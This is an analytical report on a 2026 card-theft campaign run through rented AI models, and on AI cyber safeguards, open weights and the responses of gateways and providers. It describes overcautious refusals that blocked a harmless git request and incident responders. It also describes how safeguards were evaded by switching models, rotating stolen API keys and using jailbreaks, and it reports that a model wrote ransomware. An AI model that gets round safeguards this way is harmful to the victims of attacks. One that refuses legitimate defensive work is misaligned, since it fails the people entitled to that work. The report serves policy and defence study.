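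Anthropic's public statements don't make clear whether it extended the automatic blocking to Opus 4.6. In the July version of *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the company wrote that it had such safeguards on "Claude Opus and Sonnet models", without naming versions. Read literally, that includes Opus 4.6.

Other evidence, however, suggests that Opus 4.6 did not have these blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes how approved security professionals can have the blocks relaxed. Before October the program covered Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but not Opus 4.6, which would make sense if Opus 4.6 had no such blocks to relax. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security tester Helton (2026) reproduced the notice he received in April when Claude Code blocked a harmless request. In it, Anthropic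 suggested that users who kept getting refusals try an older Claude model, which has since been retired. Anthropic would have had little reason to suggest this if the same blocks had applied to its older models.

Opus 4.6 probably lacked the full set of blocks, at least in April. If it still lacked them in September, Anthropic had spent five months selling a model too capable for its cyber tests to measure, without the protection it gave the next version. If the blocks applied by then, they missed much of the September campaign, which consisted largely of mass data theft and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Anthropic listed both among the activities the blocks stopped.

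### Does an old model cancel out a new one's refusals?

The September case lends itself to a broader argument, that safeguards on new models achieve little while a capable older model is still on sale. The argument needs four premises:

1. The newer models refuse often enough to be of little use to the attacker.
2. An older model that will do the work is still on sale.
3. The older model is capable enough for the attack.
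4. The provider doesn't spot the attacker and cut them off in time.

If all four hold, better refusals change which model the attacker uses but do little to protect the victims. Opus 4.6 was clearly available, since the operator had access to it for months, but the other three are less certain.

Sela mentions the newer models' refusals only in passing, without saying how many there were or what the operator had asked for. The operator would hardly have switched models over an occasional refusal, so the refusals were probably frequent. They may also have come from a classifier rather than the model itself, which would look much the same to the user. The distinction affects the remedy, because Anthropic could put a classifier on Opus 4.6 but couldn't give it Opus 5's trained refusals.

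Price is a weak explanation for the change. Anthropic charged the same for Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The same text could take up to 35% more tokens with Opus 4.7, though, which would have raised the bill somewhat.

Helton's experience suggests that the new safeguards were uneven in their first weeks. A request about configuration options for git, a common programming tool, triggered the block. A few days after he applied to the verification programme, Anthropic approved him for dual-use work but warned that ransomware would remain off limits. According to Helton, Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware anyway. Because his approval had relaxed some safeguards, this doesn't show how the model would have responded to an anonymous customer. Anthropic also had several months to improve the safeguards before the September campaign.

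Opus 4.6 was almost certainly good enough, since the operator kept using it and the campaign succeeded. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash did much of the breaking in, so Opus 4.6 didn't have to be the best model available for hacking. Improvements in newer models also don't make an older one any worse at steering attacks.

A gateway such as OpenRouter forwards each request to a company that runs the model. For Claude, that company can be Anthropic or a cloud company that sells its models. Sela doesn't say which company handled the operator's requests.

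If Anthropic ran the model, its servers had to process the full text of every request, so its classifiers could have scanned that text even if the requests came through a gateway. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user complained that most of their prompts ended in a notice that Anthropic's cyber restrictions had stopped them. But a gateway can hide the customer's identity. Anthropic may see thousands of people's requests under the gateway's account, which makes it harder to recognise one person's campaign and leaves it to the gateway to ban individual users.

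The model may have had less oversight if a cloud company ran it. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, did not yet support human review of automated safety flags.

Even when Anthropic can see the traffic, it may not act on it quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who used a stolen API key, the credential a program uses to access a model, for roughly three weeks of further attacks. The key belonged to a victim, so its owner's details didn't help find the thief. A gateway poses a similar problem. The September operator's spending and logs span about seven weeks. Anthropic could probably have seen the operator's requests, but nothing published shows that it noticed them during the campaign.

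The premises therefore hold up fairly well for this attacker. The newer safeguards still have some value, because refusals can keep criminals away from the most powerful models. For the cyber operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic reported misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and said it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. These findings cover only what the company detected, and they are also what one would expect if attackers were moving to the less protected models.

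How much attackers lose by switching to a less protected model depends on how much weaker that model is. Opus 4.6 was only modestly weaker at hacking than Opus 4.7, so the extra protection on Opus 4.7 did little. The gap between Opus and Mythos was wider, so keeping criminals off Mythos is worth more.

### What could Anthropic do about old models?

The simplest remedy is to retire older models sooner. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. If it had given notice for Opus 4.6 on the day it released Opus 4.7, it could have withdrawn the older model in mid-June, before the earliest activity that Gambit found. It followed a similar schedule for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, giving notice on 14 April and retiring both on 15 June.

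The operator could then have tried Opus 4.5, which was also on sale. Anthropic would have had to retire every capable Claude model that lacked the new blocks, and Opus 4.6 would have lasted little more than four months. Businesses that build software around a model would have to retest that software each time. Anthropic warned that instructions written for earlier models could produce unexpected results in Opus 4.7. Researchers who compare models over time would also lose access. GitHub gave its Copilot users only a month's notice, which suggests that some customers can move quickly, but choosing another model from a menu is much easier than rebuilding a product.

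In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it retires models because of the cost and complexity of keeping them available. Misuse is not among its stated reasons. Anthropic also hopes to make past models public again at some point, which would reopen the same gap in safeguards unless the models came back with current ones.

A middle course would be to close an old model to new customers while existing ones move off it. According to the early-2026 version of its deprecation page, Anthropic did this whenever it deprecated a model. By November, the page instead defined a deprecated model as one that still worked but that Anthropic no longer recommended. The older rule would have stopped some attackers who came to Opus 4.6 after being refused elsewhere, but it might not have stopped one who used OpenRouter, which was already a customer.

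Putting the new classifiers on old models looks like the better option. Customers could keep using Opus 4.6 for writing, analysis or ordinary programming, and Anthropic wouldn't have to retrain anything. The classifiers would cost money to run and would sometimes block legitimate work, including that of security professionals who had stayed with Opus 4.6 to avoid such blocks. Anthropic might also need the cooperation of cloud companies that run the model themselves. But Anthropic had already accepted similar drawbacks for Opus 4.7, and it hasn't explained why Opus 4.6 should be treated differently.

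The need may shrink in 2027 if Anthropic retires Opus 4.6 in February. The oldest Opus model on sale could then be Opus 4.7, which has had automatic blocking from the start. The problem would return on a smaller scale whenever a new model had much stricter safeguards than the last.

Identity checks are meant to let legitimate security workers avoid the blocks. In April, Helton found the process not "exactly robust", but Anthropic has since tightened it. By December, Anthropic had three levels of access. Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and can get only the lowest level, which covers defensive work. Penetration testing requires the middle level, which is open only to organisations that can document their work and security controls. Anthropic aims to decide on the lowest level within two days and the middle one within two weeks, but high demand was delaying middle-level decisions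 beyond that. Anthropic says approved users may still be blocked by mistake.

An attacker who can use Opus 4.6 without blocks has no reason to apply, so identity checks only help if Anthropic first extends the blocks to its older models. The checks also take time, and a company that has just discovered a break-in may not be able to wait two days.

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026), OpenAI later announced that two of its own models had carried out the intrusion. Hugging Face's security team first tried to investigate with a leading American model, but the model's guardrails stopped them, according to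 Fortune (2026). Hugging Face wrote that such guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

The team switched to GLM 5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that the September operator used in Strix. The Stack reports that Hugging Face ran it on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 logs left by the intruder. Switching models helped the defenders, as it later helped the card thief.

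Hugging Face didn't name the model that refused, so the refusal can't be attributed to Anthropic. Hugging Face also has a business interest in arguing that defenders need open models, because it hosts them. But the complaint is plausible, because records of an attack contain the same commands and malicious code that a classifier looks for. Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers should allow harmless uses such as log analysis and incident response, but concedes that they block some harmless requests. If Anthropic extended those classifiers to Opus 4.6, defenders wrongly refused by Fable 5 could no longer count on the older Claude model either. Approving security teams before an emergency would reduce this problem, but only for companies that think to apply in advance.

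## Safeguards on DeepSeek, Kimi and other open-weight models

Anthropic could add new classifiers to Opus 4.6 because the model runs only on its own servers and those of a few partners. The Chinese companies whose models did most of the searching and breaking in during the September campaign had less control, because anyone could download at least two of those three models and any company with enough hardware could rent them out.

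"Chinese", "open-weight" and "weakly safeguarded" mean different things, though discussion of the breaches often treats them as interchangeable. A developer's nationality determines which laws it works under. Publishing the weights lets other people run the model. The strength of a model's safeguards depends partly on its training and partly on whoever runs it.

| | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
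| **American** | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) |
| **Chinese** | GLM 5.2 (Z.ai), DeepSeek v4 Pro | Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) |

Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max in September 2025 as a hosted model only, although it had published the weights of many other models. A Chinese model can also be closed at launch and opened later. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only on its own services from 23 October 2026 and, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

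Models in more than one cell of the table have weak safeguards. Opus 4.6, which steered the September attacks, is American and closed. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was one of four American models in a 2025 US government study. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the American models complied with only 5 to 12% of harmful requests. If that range includes gpt-oss, it held up about as well as the closed models. The result applies only to gpt-oss as OpenAI published it, before any retraining by a user.

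### What can people download?

| Model | Weights available | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Yes | MIT |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Probably | Unconfirmed |
| GLM 5.2 | Yes, since June 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Kimi K3 | Yes, since late July 2026 | Moonshot's own, restrictive |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes, since November 2026 | Moonshot's own |

The evidence that DeepSeek v4 Pro has an MIT licence, which lets people copy, change and sell a work with almost no conditions, is a summary on a minor technology site, Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). The US government's testers also class the model as open-weight. DeepSeek has usually published its main models, so v4.1 Flash is probably downloadable too. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists a version of it among Kimi's rivals, but the list includes both open and closed models, so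 it doesn't show which kind this one is.

Moonshot wrote its own licence terms for Kimi. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a DeepLearning.AI news digest, calls the K3 licence restrictive, and the download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists a separate licence for that model.

A licence won't stop a card thief, who is already breaking more serious rules. It matters more to legitimate hosting companies, which could be sued for ignoring it, so a permissive licence tends to increase the number of hosts and lower prices.

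Developers also update models without changing the main name. One host sells a "DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813", and Franzen mentions a v4.1 Flash version labeled "1017". If those numbers mean August 13 and October 17, the operator could have used one version of v4 Pro in July and another in September. The v4.1 Flash used to break into websites in September would also be older than the one Kimi competed with in October.

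### Where the model runs

The same open-weight model can have very different protection depending on whose computers run it.

| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Another company's servers | User's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Yes | Yes, unless the host alters the model | Yes, until the user removes it |
| Misuse classifier | If the developer runs one | If the host or gateway runs one | Only if the user installs one |
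| Account enforcement | By the developer | By the host or gateway | None |

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) independently compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service, with the company's filter active, with the official weights on another company's servers, without such a filter. The model's step-by-step reasoning was on in the first setup and off in the second, so any difference in the results could have come from the reasoning as well as the filter. The audit still confirms that a customer could rent the official Kimi K3 without Moonshot's filter.

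In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate and said that filtering by its separate risk-control system raised safety to a higher standard. That system is part of DeepSeek's service and isn't included with the downloadable model.

The September operator rented models through OpenRouter. Any requests that OpenRouter passed to independent hosts fall in the middle column, but it may have sent others to the developers' own services.

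The operator rented DeepSeek and GLM on somebody else's servers and so couldn't retrain them to strip out their refusals, which critics of open release often warn attackers will do. Unless a host had altered the models, their trained refusals were intact when the operator used them to break into websites.

Open weights could still have helped the operator in other ways. Other companies hosting DeepSeek's model didn't have to run DeepSeek's filters, and they could have kept supplying the model even if DeepSeek had banned the operator. But OpenRouter handled the account and could have closed it, cutting off access to DeepSeek, GLM and Claude together. If the operator had been running a private copy of a model, nobody could have cut off access to it this way.

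Running one of these models privately would have been expensive. DeepSeek v4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Doolpa. Even at half a byte each, they take up 800 gigabytes of memory, many times what an ordinary computer has. A criminal who spent less than $20,000 on a whole campaign had good reason to rent, and may not have realized that renting allowed someone else to intervene.

### What the safeguard tests found

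Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have done much of the public testing of Chinese models. CAISI tested older DeepSeek models in September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* both cover a model that the September operator used, and the UK AISI paper also covers DeepSeek v4 Pro. The two bodies tested Kimi K3 together (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

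Private organisations have tested them too. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined DeepSeek v4 Pro for the research group FAR.AI. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) tested Z.ai's next model for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

| Tester and date | Model | Result | Used in September? |
|---|---|---|---|
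| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Complied with 94% of openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak; American models, 8% | No, older |
| Struppek and colleagues, May 2026 | DeepSeek v4 Pro | Refused all direct harmful requests; safeguards failed 98–100% of the time under attack | Yes, perhaps a later update |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM 5.2 | Refused most of 30 openly malicious requests; refused none of ten hacking tasks | Yes |
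| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM 5.2 | Occasional refusals from DeepSeek; safeguards barely affected the tests | Yes, perhaps a later update of DeepSeek |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Safeguards did not prevent offensive hacking | Unconfirmed |
| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | GLM 5.3 | Safeguards failed 64–100% of the time under simple attacks | No, newer |

The 2025 comparison of 94% with 8%, the most striking result in the table, is a poor guide to the September campaign. It measures how DeepSeek R1-0528 responded to openly malicious requests disguised by a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get round a model's refusals. The operator used much newer models, and nothing in Sela's account suggests that a jailbreak was needed.

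CAISI's 2026 assessment of GLM 5.2 is more useful because it tested two kinds of request. The first kind was 30 malicious requests on subjects such as planning attacks and evading defences, each stating a harmful or unauthorised purpose. GLM 5.2 refused most of these, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The second kind was ten tasks in which GLM 5.2 worked as an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It had up to 300 turns per task and never refused.

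The operator's scans looked more like the second kind, since Strix gave GLM 5.2 a website and told it to look for weaknesses. A model that refuses openly criminal requests can still do all of that work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a similar result from the nonprofit SaferAI, which found that GLM 5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks SaferAI gave it.

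The results show that GLM 5.2's refusals depended heavily on the request stating a bad purpose, which somebody trying to steal card data has no reason to do. A score of zero refusals doesn't prove bad training, because security researchers do the same tasks, writing attacks for known flaws to show that the flaws are serious.

CAISI ran GLM 5.2 on its own servers without adding filters, and it warns that the developer's service or a commercial host might give different results. Its test is therefore a fair match for a host without a classifier, but a worse one for Z.ai's own service. CAISI left the developers' usual classifiers on for the American models in its safeguard tests. This is a sensible way to compare what customers get, but it partly compares services rather than just models.

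UK AISI tested DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM 5.2 on 70 hacking tasks and some longer attacks on simulated networks. DeepSeek occasionally refused, mostly on reverse engineering tasks, which involve working out how a finished program operates, but its refusals did little to hinder the tests.

The closest published match to the operator's route is a sales pitch from Fireworks AI, a company that rents out open-weight models. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 available now on Fireworks* advertises that DeepSeek v4 Pro refused none of 840 security tasks. Fireworks has an obvious interest in publishing that result, but the result is consistent with what UK AISI found. The post also shows that at least one host treats the lack of refusals as a selling point.

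Struppek and colleagues tested v4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service, so any filters DeepSeek applied there didn't prevent the failures. Using the developer's service instead of an independent host may therefore add less protection than the access table suggests.

The evidence is weakest for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, the model that carried out the break-ins, because nobody appears to have published a test of its safeguards. The security blog dualuse tested the capabilities of its predecessor, v4 Flash, which failed to complete a break-in in any scenario. The September results could mean that DeepSeek had improved the model, that Cairn made it more effective, or that many online shops were easier to hack than the test sites.

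The same blog found that DeepSeek v4 Pro did better when combined with another model, GLM 5.1, than alone. The September operator also mixed models, passing Strix's scans to Cairn. Tests of one model at a time may therefore understate what such an operator can do.

Kimi K3's safeguards did no better than GLM 5.2's in these tests. The joint assessment found that they did not stop Kimi from writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or attacking a simulated company network. Kimi was also the more capable attacker, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM 5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-protected companies.

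CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win. Its 2025 announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates", and a neutral laboratory would not usually present a test that way. But the 2026 results don't all favour the United States. CAISI found GLM 5.2 fairly resistant to jailbreaks, and British testers reached similar conclusions about the model's hacking ability. The finding that these models will do technical hacking work is well supported.

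### How long can refusals hold back a skill?

Even if every company with a closed model stopped criminals from using it for hacking, the protection would last only until an open-weight model could do the same work. Barry estimated that delay for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM 5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

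In July, UK AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four to five months after Claude Mythos 5 came out.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models in hacking than they do overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months across all kinds of work in early 2026. The gap may be wider in hacking partly because closed models got much better at it in the spring, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

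Half a year is an average, and some skills take longer to spread. On a test of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chose, while the best American models did so on about 20. Two models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths, so a particular attack may become possible well before or after the average date.

The gap measures only how long the most advanced skills stay exclusive to closed models, and the September operator didn't need those skills. UK AISI and CAISI both found that GLM 5.2, released on 16 June, had hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February. An open-weight model had therefore caught up with Opus 4.6 in hacking before the earliest activity that Gambit found, in July.

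If Anthropic had blocked the operator from Opus 4.6 completely, the operator could have switched to a model with comparable hacking scores that was already available on the same gateway. This weakens the case that better safeguards on Opus 4.6 would have ended the campaign, but they could still have helped because Opus 4.6 was better at some tasks. In UK AISI's simulated network attacks, GLM 5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM 5.2 scored 42%, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek v4 Pro.

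Those skills matter most for steering a long job from vague instructions, which is what Claude did in Hermes. Without Claude, the operator would probably have had more failed jobs or more typing to do. The campaign might have been smaller, but it probably would have continued.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek v4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek didn't get as far as the other two, but an attacker could run dozens of failed attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

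### Should developers publish the weights?

The main argument against publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking is that the developer can't take them back. UK AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

Open-weight models now have significant hacking skills. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Software companies normally rely on having some time between publishing a fix and criminals exploiting the flaw. An open-weight model with this ability can shorten that time for anyone who has a copy.

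Anthropic responded by giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before criminals had similarly capable models, according to Fasano and colleagues. If Epoch's estimate is about right, holding back a closed model gives defenders roughly six months. That is enough time to repair many flaws in widely used software, but probably not for thousands of small shops to update their websites.

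*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a June newsletter from Risky Business, was less hopeful. It argued that freely available models had come so close to closed ones that restricting the closed ones no longer made much difference. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. "Moot" is an overstatement if defenders make good use of the delay that restrictions provide. The argument is much stronger for attacks like the September ones, which needed only skills that were already widespread.

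Defenders also have good reason to use open-weight models, as Hugging Face's switch to GLM 5.2 in July showed. Fireworks says checks on Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 blocked a standard security test that DeepSeek v4 Pro could run. A company may also be unable to send stolen passwords and customer records to an outside AI provider, and an open-weight model lets it keep them on its own machines.

Even critics such as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM 5.3 can benefit people securing their systems. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same skills varies from case to case. A large software company with a security team can use a new model to find and fix flaws within days. A shop that pays someone to look after its website twice a year gains very little, while an attacker who scans the site gains a lot.

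Researchers also need access to weights because some safety research involves examining or changing a model's parameters, which a hosted service doesn't allow. UK AISI relies on open weights for some of its work. Businesses value open weights because a supplier can't withdraw a model they have downloaded.

People in this debate often have a financial interest in it. Anthropic would gain if governments restricted its open-weight competitors, and Hugging Face and Fireworks make money from open models. Their arguments can still be right, but these interests are a good reason to give more weight to the government tests and to what happened in the breaches.

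The September campaign partly supports both sides. Criminals abused a closed American model for weeks, so keeping a model closed doesn't by itself prevent misuse. But Anthropic could still change the safeguards on Opus 4.6 after the breaches, whereas Z.ai can't do that for every copy of GLM 5.2.

Any restriction would also have to apply in China to affect DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, already require a provider that finds customers breaking the law to restrict or cut off their access, keep records and report them. But the measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't require an American company that hosts DeepSeek to monitor its customers, and they provide no way to monitor a private copy.

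Chinese developers can train models to avoid some subjects. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored on political questions in Chinese and much less so in English. The weak safeguards against technical hacking tasks therefore probably reflect the developers' priorities, as well as the difficulty of telling an attacker from a security tester. According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results for GLM 5.2's hacking ability or safeguards.

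Moonshot has tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes Moonshot's account of measuring the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately lowering it. This approach has an advantage over refusals and classifiers because a model running on a private machine will still lack the skill unless somebody trains it back in.

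Any reduction in Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits doesn't seem to have made it a weak attacker. UK AISI found that it matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, the first open-weight model to reach that level. Attacking a network involves much more than writing exploits, so Moonshot may have reduced that skill while its general training improved planning, programming and persistence, which paying customers want and attackers also need.

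Governments could instead regulate the companies that rent out open-weight models. A host could run a misuse classifier on DeepSeek, as Anthropic does on Claude, and developers could keep publishing weights. Such a rule would have affected the September operator, who rented everything, but not Hugging Face's investigators, who ran GLM 5.2 on their own machines. Some attackers would move to hosts in other countries or buy their own hardware, but either could be a serious expense or nuisance for a criminal paying a few dollars per target.

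## How the model providers and intermediaries responded

The September operator rented every model, so several companies could have interrupted the work. OpenRouter held the customer account, and other companies ran the models behind it. There is no public evidence that any of them cut the operator off before Gambit published its findings on 22 September, when the campaign was still running.

Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenRouter don't appear to have commented publicly on either campaign by early December 2026. Their silence is weak evidence that they did nothing, because companies often ban customers without announcing it and may keep quiet while police investigate. A ban might not have ended the campaign, since the operator could have opened another account.

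| Party | What it controlled | Public statement on the campaigns | Known action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | The September operator's account | None found | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, where it ran the model itself | None found | Unknown for this operator; banned other hackers |
| DeepSeek | Its own service, but not other hosts' copies | None found | Unknown |
| Z.ai | Its own service, but not other hosts' copies | Unclear | Unknown |
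| Moonshot | Its own service; use of Kimi unconfirmed | Unclear | Unknown |
| le1xia0 | The original version of Cairn | Said Cairn was not designed for attacks | Unknown |
| Shadowserver | None of the attacker's servers | Unclear | Helped Gambit's takedown and notification effort |
| Cloudflare | Its own network services | Said the attacker kept creating servers, according to InternetUA | Worked with Gambit to block the attacker's infrastructure |

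### What could OpenRouter see?

OpenRouter gives its customers access to more than 300 models from more than 60 providers, according to Coin Insider. A request from one of the operator's harnesses would have gone through these steps:

1. The operator opened an account and paid for its use, which gave OpenRouter whatever contact and payment details the operator chose to supply.
2. The harness sent OpenRouter a prompt. In an agent's case, this usually includes the goal, the earlier steps and the target's responses.
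3. OpenRouter passed the prompt to a company that ran the chosen model.
4. That company sent the model's answer back through OpenRouter, including any command for the harness to carry out.
5. OpenRouter charged the operator's account.

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied services of this kind in *Your Agent Is Mine*, which Rankiteo's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS* (2026) summarises. They found that a gateway ends the customer's encrypted connection and can read everything in plain text, including prompts, passwords for AI services and the model's instructions to the harness. They worried that a dishonest operator could steal those passwords or change what an agent does. The same access would also let an operator look for signs of crime.

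It isn't clear whether OpenRouter scanned the September operator's prompts or had any record of them afterward. A gateway that can read prompts doesn't necessarily do so or keep copies, and many customers would object if it did.

Billing records alone probably wouldn't have exposed the operator. The account spent about $250 a day in the four weeks to 25 August, which a small software company might also spend. Heavy use of Strix wouldn't have proved wrongdoing, because legitimate security testers use it too. The prompts were more revealing, especially those about hiding planted code and clearing traces.

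OpenRouter was also the only company that could have connected the stages of the attacks, because all of the evidence passed through it, apparently under one account. The scans, the break-ins and the operator's typed instructions went to different models, so three or four companies may each have received only part of the evidence.

The companies running the models had less control over the customer. They could refuse individual requests or ask OpenRouter to investigate, but they might not have known who was sending the requests. Blocking all traffic from OpenRouter would have stopped the operator, but it would also have blocked many honest customers.

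OpenRouter could close the account without that side effect. Its terms are useful here mainly because they can give it grounds to act before anyone has proved a crime, since they are unlikely to deter someone who is already stealing card data. Closing the account might have delayed the operator by only a few days, because a criminal can register again under another name. Someone with thousands of stolen card numbers could also pay as another person, though there is no evidence that this operator did.

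OpenRouter could also check whether payment details or network addresses from the September account reappeared on a later one. That would help it remove repeat offenders and might show whether the same person ran both campaigns.

### What did Anthropic report about other hackers?

Anthropic's September threat report covers misuse of Claude that the company had disrupted up to August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and political influence operations. Anthropic says it stopped the activity in each case and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It also shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

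The main hacking cases involve five groups or clusters, which Anthropic identifies by number:

| Group | Who they were | What they attacked | Main difference from the September operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, many tied to Ukraine | Espionage |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal collective | Software suppliers, retailers and others | Extortion, often using stolen credentials |
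| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha | About 50 organisations | Espionage and research into software flaws |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminals | Hotel booking and financial technology platforms, then about 30 AI companies | Sought access to an unreleased Claude model |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, including European political parties and media | Political motive |

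None of these cases matches the September operator. GTG-10007 is the closest in language and methods. Its members used teams of agents that kept their memory between sessions, as Hermes does, and one of the group's targets was a retailer. Two members were undergraduates at a Chinese university. But the group conducted espionage, and Anthropic found that its members did hands-on hacking only against victims in China. The September operator stole payment cards, 79% of which belonged to Americans, according to Constantin.

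One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate was closer in motive, since they ran an online shop for stolen card records. But they spoke French and mostly got into companies with credentials collected from mobile apps and public code.

The lack of a match doesn't show that Anthropic missed the September operator, because it could have banned them at any point without including the case in its threat report. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so a thief who used existing tools to attack online shops might not have qualified. The report also stops in August, whereas Gambit's most detailed evidence comes from mid-September.

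The threat report is also of little help in judging how popular Opus 4.6 was with hackers, because its summary doesn't separate Opus 4.6 from newer Opus models. The report's one misuse case involving Anthropic's more powerful Fable or Mythos models was about copying Claude's abilities, not hacking.

A separate Anthropic study analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, an average of 16 a week. Anthropic may have banned more, because the study counts only the accounts it analysed. The figure shows that Anthropic enforces its rules on hacking, but not how many hackers it missed or how long the others used its models before they were banned.

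The activist in GTG-50029 ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with those of the real owners. Anthropic says all the keys in these thefts came from its customers' systems, not its own.

Tips from outside can help Anthropic find abusive users. In one of the influence cases, the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian-speaking user producing propaganda in the Central African Republic. Anthropic then reviewed the activity and removed the account. Gambit had unusually good material for a similar tip, including the prompts the operator had typed into Hermes. If Anthropic ran the model and still had records of the requests, it could have searched for those prompts and asked OpenRouter to close the account behind them.

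It isn't clear whether Gambit gave this material to Anthropic or OpenRouter. A tip after Gambit recovered the server would have come too late for many of the victims, but it could still have disrupted the rest of the campaign.

### What could the Chinese developers do?

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot could act only on requests that OpenRouter sent to their own services, and nobody has published a breakdown of where the requests went.

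DeepSeek had the most reason to investigate because its models appear in the evidence from both campaigns, while Z.ai's GLM 5.2 appears only in the September evidence. Kimi's role is unconfirmed, so Moonshot may have had nothing to respond to.

DeepSeek and Moonshot can both set rules for customers of their own services, but they license their downloadable models differently. The MIT licence reported for DeepSeek v4 Pro doesn't ban hacking, and DeepSeek can't use it to make a hosting company monitor its customers. Moonshot uses its own licences for Kimi, so it can impose more conditions on hosts, though these would only help if Moonshot enforced them.

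China's rules for public AI services also require both companies to report customers who break the law to the authorities. A Chinese developer could therefore ban a hacker and report the case without the public hearing of it, so the number of public threat reports a company issues is a poor measure of how much abuse it stops.

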